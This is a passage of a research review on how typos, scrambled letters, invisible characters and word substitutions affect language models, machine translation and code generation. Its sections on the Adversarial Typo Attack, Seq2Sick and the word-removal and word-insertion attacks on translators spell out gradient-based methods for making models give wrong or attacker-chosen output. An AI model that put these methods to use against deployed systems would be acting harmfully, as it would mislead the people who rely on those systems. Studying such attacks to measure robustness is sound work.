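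### Do size, reasoning or instruction tuning help?

Larger models generally lose a smaller share of their accuracy to typos. In points, the advantage can disappear. The next table shows the losses of the instruction-tuned models that Zhao and colleagues tested at a typo rate of 10%, with the loss in points worked out from their published scores:

| Family and sizes | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
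| Gemma (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
| OLMo (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

The largest Gemma model lost about as many points as the smallest, but it started from a much higher score. Small models have fewer correct answers to lose, and some of those are lucky guesses.

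Larger models had a clearer advantage when the difference in size was bigger. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on GSM8K, wrong keys lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 18 points and that of Llama 3.3 70B by one point. Swapped letters lowered their scores by 28 and 13 points. In the heavier tests by Romanou and colleagues, typos lowered the score of Qwen3 4B by 9.3 points and that of the 32B version by 7.5.

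*LANTERN* (2026) found that robustness depended on both the model and the dataset. On one reasoning test, noisy text lowered the score of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, by 9.8%, but slightly raised the score of the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

Size does not reliably protect a model's confidence scores either. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones from the same family, but the errors in their stated probabilities sometimes grew as much or more. Ayadi and colleagues found that larger models' uncertainty scores were worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when the questions contained errors.

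Step-by-step reasoning may help a model work out what a misspelled word should be, but the measured benefit is small. Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering questions with typos, missing function words or extra spaces. Reasoning reduced its average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Reasoning seemed to make GPT-5.4 more sensitive to typos. Wrong-key typos lowered its score by an average of 14.7 points with high reasoning and 9.3 without reasoning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model builds on an early misreading during a long chain of reasoning instead of correcting it. The evidence is weak because the averages come from 400 questions and the effect reversed on PIQA, where reasoning reduced the loss from 16 points to 8.

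Their results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, were also mixed. On the three tests other than GSM8K, typos from hitting wrong keys lowered its score by an average of 9.7 points when it answered directly and 5.7 when it worked step by step. On GSM8K, swapped letters lowered its accuracy more when it worked step by step (from 90% to 70%) than when it answered directly (from 42% to 40%), though it was still far more accurate with the steps.

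Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues found that it raised scores with and without typos but did not narrow the gap between them. The instruction-tuned Gemma models' mathematics scores fell from about 48 to 33 when 40% of the words had typos. Tuned models often lost at least as many points as the untuned versions.

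Putting solved examples in the prompt did not help either. Typos lowered the Gemma and Qwen models' scores by nearly the same amount with zero, one, three or five examples. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, examples made one model much more vulnerable to typos. Qwen3 32B lost 18.3 points with examples and 7.5 without.

### When a search picks the typos

Random typos often land where they do little harm, but an attacker can choose more harmful places. Zhu and colleagues tested four open models on mathematics problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Swapping letters in the parts needed for the solution lowered scores by 21.0 points on average, compared with 2.5 points when the swaps were in the irrelevant sentence.

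The Adversarial Typo Attack, which Gan and colleagues published in 2024, does this with gradients. It needs white-box access, and it pushes the model towards one fixed reply: "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." With Q for the question and T for this reply, the attack looks for typos that minimise

L = −log p(T | Q),

which is the same as making the reply more probable. Each round has four steps:

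1. Compute the gradient of L and use it to rank the words by their influence on L.
2. Pick one of the top words at random, pick a letter in it, and make a common typing error there, such as a doubled letter or an extra space.
3. Repeat step 2 to make a batch of candidate questions, each with one new typo.
4. Run the model on the candidates, keep the one with the lowest L, and start the next round from it.

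The number of rounds determines the number of edits. The fixed reply makes the attack easy to apply to any question, because the attacker doesn't need to choose a particular wrong answer. But the typos that make a refusal more likely aren't necessarily the ones that most damage the reasoning, so a search aimed directly at wrong answers might work better.

The attack worked well on small models. Gan and colleagues then gave the questions they had altered against Mistral-7B to larger models. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, with the models reasoning step by step:

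| Model | How the typos were chosen | No edits | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | On the model itself | 43.7% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma-7B | On the model itself | 39.9% | 38.7% | 36.8% | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | On the model itself | 27.3% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 14.7% | 10.6% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | On Mistral-7B | 68.5% | 66.7% | 62.8% | 57.9% | 53.4% |
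| GPT-3.5 | On Mistral-7B | 72% | 68% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | On Mistral-7B | 88% | 87% | 86% | 84% | 81% |

Eight edits cut Mistral-7B's accuracy by more than half. Typos found by search did more harm than random ones on GSM8K and two other reasoning tests. Averaged over all three tests, four random typos lowered Vicuna-33B's accuracy by 0.6 points, while four typos found by searching on Mistral-7B lowered it by 9.7 points.

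The search most often added extra spaces, and nearly half of the words it edited were nouns. In GSM8K, it also often edited "many", "each", "total" and "two". A misspelled "two" is usually still readable, but these words express the quantities in a problem, so misreading one can easily change the answer.

GPT-4 lost only seven points with eight edits, but nobody searched for typos that harm GPT-4. Typos chosen on one model usually do less damage to another, as Charmer's transfer tests showed. The test therefore can't support Gan and colleagues' conclusion that the small loss is a sign of human-level comprehension. The result also comes from samples of 100 questions and a June 2023 version of the model.

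The same reasoning applies to the newer models tested with random typos. An attacker allowed the same number and kinds of typos could do at least as much damage as the random ones, because the attacker could choose those same typos. Claude Opus 4.5's 74.4% is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy against the best such attack. These tests didn't measure how much further a search for damaging typos could lower it.

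Typos in the instructions matter less than typos in the question, at least for some models. PromptRobust, a 2023 benchmark originally called PromptBench, tested models on altered prompts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites the benchmark as showing performance drops of roughly 20% to 33% from changes as small as typos and grammatical errors. When Gan and colleagues used the benchmark's version of DeepWordBug, which misspells only the instructions, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Vicuna-33B each lost about 0.1 points on average. Large drops on older models therefore do not show that later models are equally sensitive to the wording of their instructions.

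### Changing whole words

Large models handle changed words better than misspelled ones when the changes aren't chosen to cause errors. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions, and most models lost less than one point, while two Llama models improved. GPT-5 was the exception and lost 4.8 points. Rewording by a language model may make a question easier by replacing unusual phrasing with phrasing that models tend to produce, so the test may understate the effect of human rewording.

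Even wrong words often did no harm. Mibayashi and Ohshima replaced Japanese words with others that sound the same, a common slip when conversion software offers several candidates. In a question about which games console "currently" had a certain controller, the word for "currently" became the word for "original sin". Average accuracy fell only from 60.9% to 60.5%, probably because the rest of the question still made its meaning clear. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, swapping two neighbouring words lowered open models' scores by an average of 2.2 points, and typing everything in lower case caused no measurable drop.

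An attack that searches for harmful synonyms is a much harder test. In the tests of Charmer, TextFooler made Llama 2 misclassify most of the film reviews, though some of its rewrites will have changed the reviews' meaning. The tests of rewording and sound-alike words used newer models but did not search for the most harmful changes, so they cannot show whether those models would resist an attack like TextFooler.

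## Why can large models read scrambled words yet fail on misspelled ones?

Some large language models can solve a mathematics problem when every word's letters are in random order, but fail when each word contains several typos. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, measured this on GSM8K. They altered only words of three or more letters, so digits and words such as "of" stayed intact, and they compared three kinds of change:

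- Shuffling puts all of a word's letters in random order, including the first and last. One problem began "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi", for "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber".
- Misspelling makes four edits to the same word in turn. It deletes an inner letter, replaces a character with a look-alike or a neighbouring key, swaps two adjacent characters and inserts a random letter.
- Invisible characters go after every visible character and every space, up to three at a time.

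Four edits to one word are far more than ordinary typing errors, which MulTypo imitates by making one error at a time. These are the accuracies when the researchers altered every eligible word, or added three invisible characters after each visible one:

| Model | Unaltered | Shuffled | Misspelled | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 90.4% | 16.0% | 70.6% |
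| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.6% | 11.9% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 71.6% | 3.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 62.2% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 40.7% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 35.8% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 14.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat are the same 2025 model, with and without a long reasoning phase respectively. The Qwen3 models in the table also answered without a long reasoning phase. Shuffling also did less harm than misspelling when fewer words were altered. With 30% of eligible words altered, DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 91.9% of the shuffled problems and 74.8% of the misspelled ones.

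A model's ability to read shuffled words depends heavily on its size. Qwen3-4B solved 90.9% of the clean problems but only 7.1% of the fully shuffled ones, so it could do the mathematics but usually couldn't read the shuffled questions. Accuracy on the shuffled problems rose to 26.7% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 62.2% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Size helped much less when each word had four typos. The problems come from GSM8K, which has been public since 2021, so the models may also recognise some of them from their training data, which would make the scrambled versions easier to read.

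### Shuffling keeps the letters

Zhuo and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information about the original word remains. A shuffled word still has all its letters. The five letters of "tsolb" have 120 possible orders, but only two are common English words, "bolts" and "blots", and the rest of the sentence makes it easy to tell which is meant.

When the four edits are applied in turn to "bolts", deleting the "l" gives "bots", which could also have come from "boats", "boots" or "bouts". Replacing the "t" with "f" then gives "bofs", swapping the "o" and "f" gives "bfos", and inserting an "m" gives "bfoms". No reader could work out the original word from "bfoms" alone. The surrounding words might help, but not if they have all been edited the same way.

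This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it directly by varying only how much information an edit destroys. The closest evidence comes from applying each type of edit alone. Deletion, which removes a letter, did the most harm, and insertion, which keeps all the original letters in order, did the least. Even with every eligible word altered, no single type lowered accuracy by more than 40%, so the collapse to near zero required several edits per word.

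### Are the broken tokens to blame?

Shuffling and misspelling both break familiar tokens into fragments. To isolate this effect, Zhuo and colleagues left the text unaltered and fed it to the models one character per token. Qwen3-30B solved 91.4% of the problems this way, compared with 94.1% normally, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 93.6% to 88.3%. Cutting each word at a random point and tokenising the two halves separately did less harm, with Qwen3-30B scoring 93.5% and Llama 3.1 70B scoring 93.2%. Broken tokens alone therefore explain little of the damage in these two models. The smallest Qwen3 model fell much further with single-character tokens, from 58.9% to 24.0%.

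Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found the same ability across 20 benchmarks, and it again varied widely between models. When text was split into single-character tokens, Qwen2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0%.

Zheng and colleagues traced much of this robustness to instruction tuning. Given a question in single-character tokens, models without instruction tuning produced garbled replies containing words such as "haviin" and "hoome". Yet these models had understood the words. When asked to repeat a word given in unusual tokens, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%. Neither version could reliably tell a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens from a real misspelling: the untuned model scored 48.2% and the tuned one 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers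 infer that both versions take the odd tokens for spelling mistakes, and that the untuned model continues the text with similar mistakes while the tuned model has learnt to reply in correct spelling.

A further experiment supports this. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on instructions and answers, with and without the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Common English words made up 79% of the words in its replies to character-level questions with the markers, but only 7% without them.

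The ability is weaker outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested models in 27 languages by splitting the same text into random alternative tokens. Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its normal score on average, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B 9.9%. Scores fell more in languages that the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces.

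Tokenisation can still make wrong letters more harmful. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted an "A" after every character, accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two after each. The tokeniser had often merged a single "A" with the letter beside it, which hid the original letter inside an unfamiliar token. When the researchers forced one token per character, one inserted "A" did less harm than two.

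*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that at a noise rate of 10%, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a word changed 1.0 to 1.7. It also reports that character noise disturbs tokens 4 to 10 times as much as word deletion at equal noise rates, but equal rates mean several times as many character edits, because a text has several times as many characters as words. The number of changed tokens doesn't fully predict the harm. When both kinds of edit changed the same number, deleting words moved a sentence's internal representation about three times as far.

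### Does it help to write out the clean problem first?

A person faced with a scrambled question might write out a corrected copy before answering. Qwen3-30B often did this without being asked. Zhuo and colleagues tested whether it helped by telling the model to rewrite the problem, or not to:

| Altered words | No instruction | Told to rewrite | Told not to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% shuffled | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
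| 50% shuffled | 60.5% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| 70% shuffled | 51.3% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
| 100% shuffled | 40.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% |
| 30% misspelled | 48.2% | 48.7% | 47.6% |
| 70% misspelled | 12.2% | 9.1% | 14.5% |

Rewriting the problems before solving them added seven to nine points when some of the words were intact, and nothing when every word was shuffled. It made almost no difference to lightly misspelled problems and may have hurt with heavier misspelling, since a wrong guess in the copy carries over into the solution. The model also solved most of the lightly shuffled problems when told not to rewrite them, so much of the recovery must happen without a written copy.

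Instructions helped more when the text had one invisible character after each visible one. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0% with an instruction to remove meaningless characters, and to 78.8% with a worked example. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction and to 50.8% with the example. Because these prompts also included information about what was wrong with the text, rewriting alone may not explain the gains.

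Without such help, Qwen3-30B solved 93% of the problems it had copied correctly, 28% of those it had copied with errors and 33% of those it hadn't copied at all. A correct copy may just be a sign that the model had already understood the problem. The sorting is also uncertain, because Qwen3-30B judged which copies were correct. When 30% of words were misspelled, it solved only 70% of the problems whose copies it had judged correct, far below its 94.1% on clean text, so some of those copies had probably lost an important detail.

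When the model copied the letters "t", "h" and "e" with invisible characters between them, it wrote "the" as a single token instead of spelling the word out. It had therefore recovered the word before it began writing.

### Recovering a word from its letters

That hidden recovery could rely on the scrambled letters or on a guess from context. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, tried to separate these two sources in Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They chose words of at least ten letters that normally form a single token and shuffled a set share of the inner letters, such as turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp". They also replaced some or all of the surrounding words with blanks.

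Researchers measured the cosine similarity at each layer between the vector for the intact word and the vector for the last token of the scrambled one. The two vectors were unrelated at the start, but the score rose through the layers. It ended close to 1 when only a quarter of the inner letters had moved, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them had. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score for heavily scrambled words fell in the later layers. Removing the context barely changed these scores, so the models seemed to rebuild the words mainly from their letters. Some attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw information from other tokens, consistently focused on the pieces of the scrambled word.

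This result may not extend to short words. Long words have few plausible anagrams, so context adds little, but a model would need context to tell a scrambled "bolts" from a scrambled "blots". Llama also reads from left to right, so the words after a scrambled one cannot affect the vector at that word's position. The model could still use them when working out its answer, and this measurement would not detect that.

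Zhuo and colleagues suggest that rotary position encoding makes models robust to shuffled letters. Most current models use this encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating its vectors, and it may let them treat neighbouring letters as a group whatever their order. The researchers did not test the idea, for instance by comparing otherwise similar models with different encodings. Rotary encoding can't be the whole explanation, because the small Qwen3 models also use it and can hardly read shuffled words.

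Their account of invisible characters is also tentative. They found attention heads in Qwen3-14B that attend mostly to the visible letters, and suggest that the model filters out the noise this way. But they observed this with three invisible characters per letter, where Qwen3-14B solved only 0.3% of the problems, so the heads evidently weren't enough. Accuracy also depended heavily on how varied the noise was. Qwen3-30B reached 67.1% when the same invisible character appeared throughout, but only about 2% when the characters were chosen at random from a set of 256.

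### How the damage spreads through the layers

Chan and colleagues studied GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, by comparing its internal vectors for clean and altered text at every layer. Typos and random characters changed the vectors most, while shuffling the tokens within a passage left them fairly similar to the clean ones. The typo result is hard to interpret because a typo can add tokens and shift every later word, so the tenth vector of each text may belong to different words. The measurements therefore can't show whether GPT-2 repairs a misspelled word across its layers, as Llama appears to do with scrambled ones.

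Replacing whole tokens avoids this problem because it keeps the positions aligned. Replacements chosen by gradient changed GPT-2's internal vectors more than random replacements at the same positions did, which is consistent with their greater effect on its output.

The researchers also ran the model on altered text while restoring one attention head's output to its value on clean text. Restoring heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to into the output brought the largest recovery. The rank correlation between copying and recovery across heads was 0.74 for replaced tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones, though copying may not cause the recovery. The test excluded typos because it requires token positions to match between the clean and altered text.

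### Models that read bytes or characters

A model can avoid broken tokens by reading characters, or the bytes computers use to store them. Each ordinary letter in English text is one byte, so a typo changes one input and leaves the rest of the word unchanged.

The usual noise test alters HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses among four endings to a text. *MambaByte* (2024) defines the test's five alterations: dropping bytes, repeating them, switching to capitals, randomising upper and lower case, and "antspeak", which writes everything in capitals with spaces between the letters.

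*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) reports that its byte-level model, BLT, scored an average of eight points higher on noisy HellaSwag than a token model trained on the same data. BLT also beat Llama 3.1, which was trained on much more data. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) compared models trained on clean text with equal data and computation. Its smaller token model fell from 54.5% on clean text to an average of 30.9% on noisy text, losing about four fifths of its advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. Every byte-level model in the comparison was more robust.

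In other tests, too, models that read smaller units of text were more robust. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), a byte-level model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.7% on HellaSwag in capitals, against 29.6% for a token-based Llama 3.2. Tao and colleagues gave one character-level model and three token models the same further training to judge how similar sentences are. With 10% of characters replaced, the character-level model kept 70% of its clean performance, while the token models kept 49% to 55%. In *KOMBO* (2026), the performance of Korean models that read characters or parts of characters declined more slowly under typos than that of models with larger tokens.

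None of these tests searched for the most harmful edits. Three of the five HellaSwag alterations only change capitals or spacing, which a simple program could largely undo before a token model reads the text. Pruthi and colleagues did search for harmful edits, and the character-only network was the most vulnerable model they tested. Larger byte-level models may do better against such attacks, but good results on random noise do not establish that.

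Reading bytes also costs more computation unless the design compensates. If an English token covers about four characters, a model that processes every byte takes four times as many steps, and its attention layers, which compare every position with every other, make about 16 times as many comparisons. BLT reduces this cost by grouping bytes into "patches". As *KazByte* (2026) explains, a small model first estimates how uncertain each next byte is:

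H(xᵢ) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability that byte i has the value v, given the bytes before it. A new patch begins wherever H exceeds a threshold. With logarithms to base 2, a byte that the small model expects with 97% probability, with one alternative at 3%, has an H of 0.19. A byte with 16 equally likely values has an H of 4. Predictable word endings therefore join long patches, while the start of a word usually begins a new one. Small networks convert bytes into patches and back, and the large model runs once per patch. Typos make text harder to predict, so a misspelled text will probably need more patches, and more computation, than a clean one.

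Developers can also avoid training a byte-level model from scratch. *Byte Latent Transformer* reports better results on several benchmarks when its large central network starts from Llama 3's parameters. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) trains a byte-level model to reproduce the behaviour of an existing token model.

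## What do small input changes do to translation, summaries and code?

A classifier's label either flips or stays the same, but a translation or summary can get slightly worse, turn into nonsense, or stay fluent while stating something false. The output may also change correctly, because the edit changed the meaning of the input. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) gives a German example in which changing one letter turns "Nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), so a system that then writes "nude" in English is correct.

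One misread word near the start can also alter everything after it, because the model generates each word partly from the words it has already produced.

### Weighing damage to the output against damage to the input

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, propose that an attack should count only if it destroys more meaning in the output than in the input. Let x be the original text, x′ the altered text, M(x) and M(x′) the system's translations of them, and y a human reference translation. The function s measures the similarity of two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. The relative damage to the output is

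d = [s(y, M(x)) − s(y, M(x′))] / s(y, M(x)),

or zero if the translation did not get worse. The attack succeeds if

s(x, x′) + d > 1.

This is the same as d > 1 − s(x, x′), where the right-hand side is the damage to the input.

To measure similarity, s, Michel and colleagues mostly used chrF, which counts the short strings of characters that two texts share, instead of human judges. In one example, the attacker misspelled three words of "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès", a sentence about reinvesting money in lawsuits. The altered sentence's similarity to the original was 0.81. The system had translated the original into a clumsy but complete English sentence, but it translated the altered version as only "de plus." The relative damage was 0.84, which is what a fall in the translation's chrF from 0.50 to 0.08 would give. Similarity and damage add up to 1.65, so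 the attack succeeded.

A second example shows a weakness of the automatic score. The attacker changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation went from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969." The similarity of the inputs was 0.54 and the measured damage was zero, so the attack failed by this criterion. Yet most French readers would understand both typos, and the translation had lost the month. The criterion is sensible, but it depends on the accuracy of the similarity score. chrF correlated with human judgments more strongly than the two other scores in the study, at 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English.

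The criterion can change which attack looks best. Michel and colleagues let a gradient-based attack replace three words per sentence under different rules. These are the average results for French to English on a transformer, the design behind most current language models:

| Permitted replacement | Similarity of inputs | Damage to output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
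| One of the ten nearest words by embedding | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.06 |

Attacks that could substitute any word did the most damage, but largely by changing the sentence's meaning. One attack replaced "Pourquoi" (why) with the French for "building". Letter swaps were the only kind that consistently scored above 1 across models and languages. chrF favours them somewhat, because a word with two swapped letters still shares many short strings with the original. Under a different metric, nearest-word replacements were closer to the original than letter swaps in Czech and German, but not in French.

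### How typos broke the first neural translators

Two earlier studies had already found severe damage, though neither weighed it against a change in the input's meaning. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, put errors into transcripts of talks and measured the translations with BLEU. This score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The systems translated into English:

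| Source language and system | Clean | Swapped letters | Wrong key | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, words built from characters | 42.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| German, characters only | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| German, word pieces | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| Czech, word pieces | 29.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 11.9 |

These error rates are high. The wrong-key errors affected every word, and the swaps affected every word of at least four letters. For the last column, the researchers collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, then used them to replace every word that had a listed misspelling, which was 40% to 51% of words. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, call such errors "hybrid" because people made the misspellings but a program inserted them into clean text. Google Translate did no better at the time,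 and its score for French fell from 43.3 to 16.7 on these errors.

The systems also failed in different ways. Belinkov and Bisk gave them a German sentence about a Cambridge study in which the inner letters of the words were scrambled. A German speaker translated it without trouble. The word-piece system copied most of the scrambled words into its English output. The character-only system repeated that the university was one of its own most important features. The third system wrote about crude oil and recycling.

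Ebrahimi and colleagues extended HotFlip's gradient estimate to translation and made one edit in every word. BLEU for French fell from 37.5 to 5.4. Random edits of the same kinds lowered it to 6.9, so choosing the edits by gradient added little. When a system is this fragile, simply lowering translation quality is a poor test of how good an attack method is.

### Removing a word or forcing one in

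Some translation errors are far more harmful than others. In 2017, Israeli police wrongly arrested a man after Facebook's system translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, the system had confused his word with another that differs by one character. That error was accidental, but an attacker could try to cause a similar one deliberately.

Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore gave the attacker two narrower goals. To remove a word, the attacker makes the edits that most reduce its probability. To force a word in, the attacker makes the edits that most raise the new word's probability in place of the old one. The rest of the translation should stay intact, so they scored each attempt by

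BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p),

where T is the original translation, T_adv is the translation after the attack, and T_p is T with only the target word changed. A ratio near 1 means that the attacker changed little else.

Gradients helped attackers much more in translation. Removing a word from a translation of French took an average of 1.9 character edits with gradients and 7.7 with random edits. In one successful attack on German text, misspelling a man's job, "Psychotherapeut", as "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the translation. The system was already weak, since it had translated his other job, violin maker, as "wizard maker".

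Attacks that tried to force a specific word into the translation succeeded less than a tenth as often when that word was the model's hundredth choice instead of its second. One attack with an unlikely target changed "Wettbewerb" (competition) in the input to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". No reader could decipher that, so a changed translation doesn't prove that the model is at fault.

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, search for whole-word replacements that make a chosen keyword appear anywhere in the output. Let zₜ(k) be the logit of keyword k at output position t. The loss is

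L = minₜ max{−ε, max_{y≠k} zₜ(y) − zₜ(k)}.

The inner difference is how far the keyword's score falls below that of the highest-scoring other word at that position, and ε is the margin by which the keyword's score should be higher. If the differences at three positions were 4.0, 0.6 and 2.5, the loss would be 0.6, and the attacker would work on the second position. With several keywords, the attack blocks any position already occupied by one keyword from being used for the others.

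The attack changes the embedding xᵢ of each input word by some vector δᵢ and minimises

L + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σᵢ min_w ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖,

where w ranges over the embeddings of real words, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. Each round has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient and move the embeddings in the direction that lowers the loss.
2. Shrink every δᵢ by a fixed length, and set it to zero if it is shorter than that. This is the effect of the λ₁ term, called a group lasso, and it leaves most words exactly as they were.
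3. Move each changed embedding to that of the nearest real word. The λ₂ term keeps this jump short.

The third part is essential. When Cheng and colleagues converted embeddings to words only at the end of the search, all 100 attempts failed. With it, the attack usually worked against recurrent networks:

| Keywords to force in | Translation: success | Words changed | News summaries: success | Words changed |
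|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.8 | 99.8% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 91.0% | 4.0 | 96.5% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 69.6% | 5.3 | 43.0% | 8.9 |

The sentences for translation averaged only 11.5 words, so forcing three keywords into the translation meant replacing nearly half of the text. Many of the replacements changed the meaning. To get "police arrest" into a summary, the attack changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". A summary of that garbled sentence could fairly mention police and an arrest. Cheng and colleagues checked meaning only with a sentiment classifier, which is a weak test. Its result changed for 2.2% of the altered texts.

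They also tried to change the word at every position in the summary, and succeeded on 86.0% of one set of news texts by changing an average of 2.2 input words. This measure overstates how much the content changed. For example, "Asia's leaders are a man of the world" and "a vision for the world" count as entirely different because "the world" falls at different positions in each.

### Translation by large language models

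Newer translation systems cope far better with typos. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, put one typo into 10% to 100% of the words and scored the results with COMET, a trained model that rates translations. They then fitted a straight line to the losses, whose slope estimates how many points a system would lose if every word had a typo. For English to French, the estimated losses were:

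| System | Clean score | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (small, one language pair) | 87.7 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 73.4 |
| NLLB (202 languages) | 88.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 25.1 |
| Tower (language model, 7B) | 88.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |

The four systems scored almost equally well on clean text, so those scores did not predict these differences. Model size and training on many languages do not fully explain them either. M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much quality as OPUS, while an NLLB model of similar size lost much less.

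The advantage also held on real social media posts in which about 7% of the words were non-standard. When translating from English to German, OPUS's estimated quality was 6.54 points lower on the raw posts than on cleaned-up versions, while GPT-3.5's was only 1.15 points lower. The direction of translation can matter too. Zhao and colleagues found that typos harm translation from English less than translation into English.

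Robust systems still make errors, and these can be harder to notice. As Peters and Martins swapped more letters in French text, the English translations from NLLB and GPT-3.5 became less accurate but stayed fluent. Less common languages remain a problem for newer systems. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) tested four systems, including GPT-5.1 and Google Translate, on Hausa with spelling errors. One system's quality score fell from 0.812 to 0.689.

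None of these tests searched for the most damaging typos. Researchers still use gradients against translation systems. For example, *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes using them to search for text that is fluent but hard to translate.

In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) misspelled only the instructions, as in "Tranzlate dhiss", and left the sentence to translate and the language names intact. Across six models, spelling errors lowered translation scores more than clumsy phrasing did, but the choice of prompt usually mattered more than either.

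The translations themselves mostly stayed the same. Scores fell because the models added remarks, repeated the source sentence or answered in the wrong language. A program that passes the output on can't skip an unwanted "here is your translation" the way a person can. Even when the request was too garbled for people to read, models often translated the sentence, sometimes after copying the request, trying to correct it or treating it as a cipher.

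### Should a translator copy errors or correct them?

*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports that, when translating social media posts, Gemma-2-9B by default corrects spelling and missing punctuation, copies emojis and most stretched-out words, and replaces swearing with milder terms. Instructions in the prompt changed this behaviour, but they did not help with expressions the model already could not translate.

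Whether a translation model should correct errors in its input depends on the use. *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) found that models often translate a sentence with scrambled word order as if the order were intact. That helps a reader who wants the likely meaning, but not a teacher who wants to see a learner's mistakes. A test that compares the output with a clean reference gives corrected output a higher score in both cases.

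There is little recent evidence on summaries. *Controllable Abstraction in Summary Generation for Large Language Models via Prompt Engineering* (2025) reports a quality score of about 0.46 on clean input and lower scores on noisy input. A single quality score cannot show whether a summary contains a false statement or leaves out a detail.

### Code

Damage to generated code is easier to define because researchers can run the program on test cases. They alter either the task description or the code the model has to continue. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes three ways to rename the most frequently used variable in a half-finished function without changing what the code does: a plausible name suggested by another model, "VAR_0", or a random string of letters and digits.

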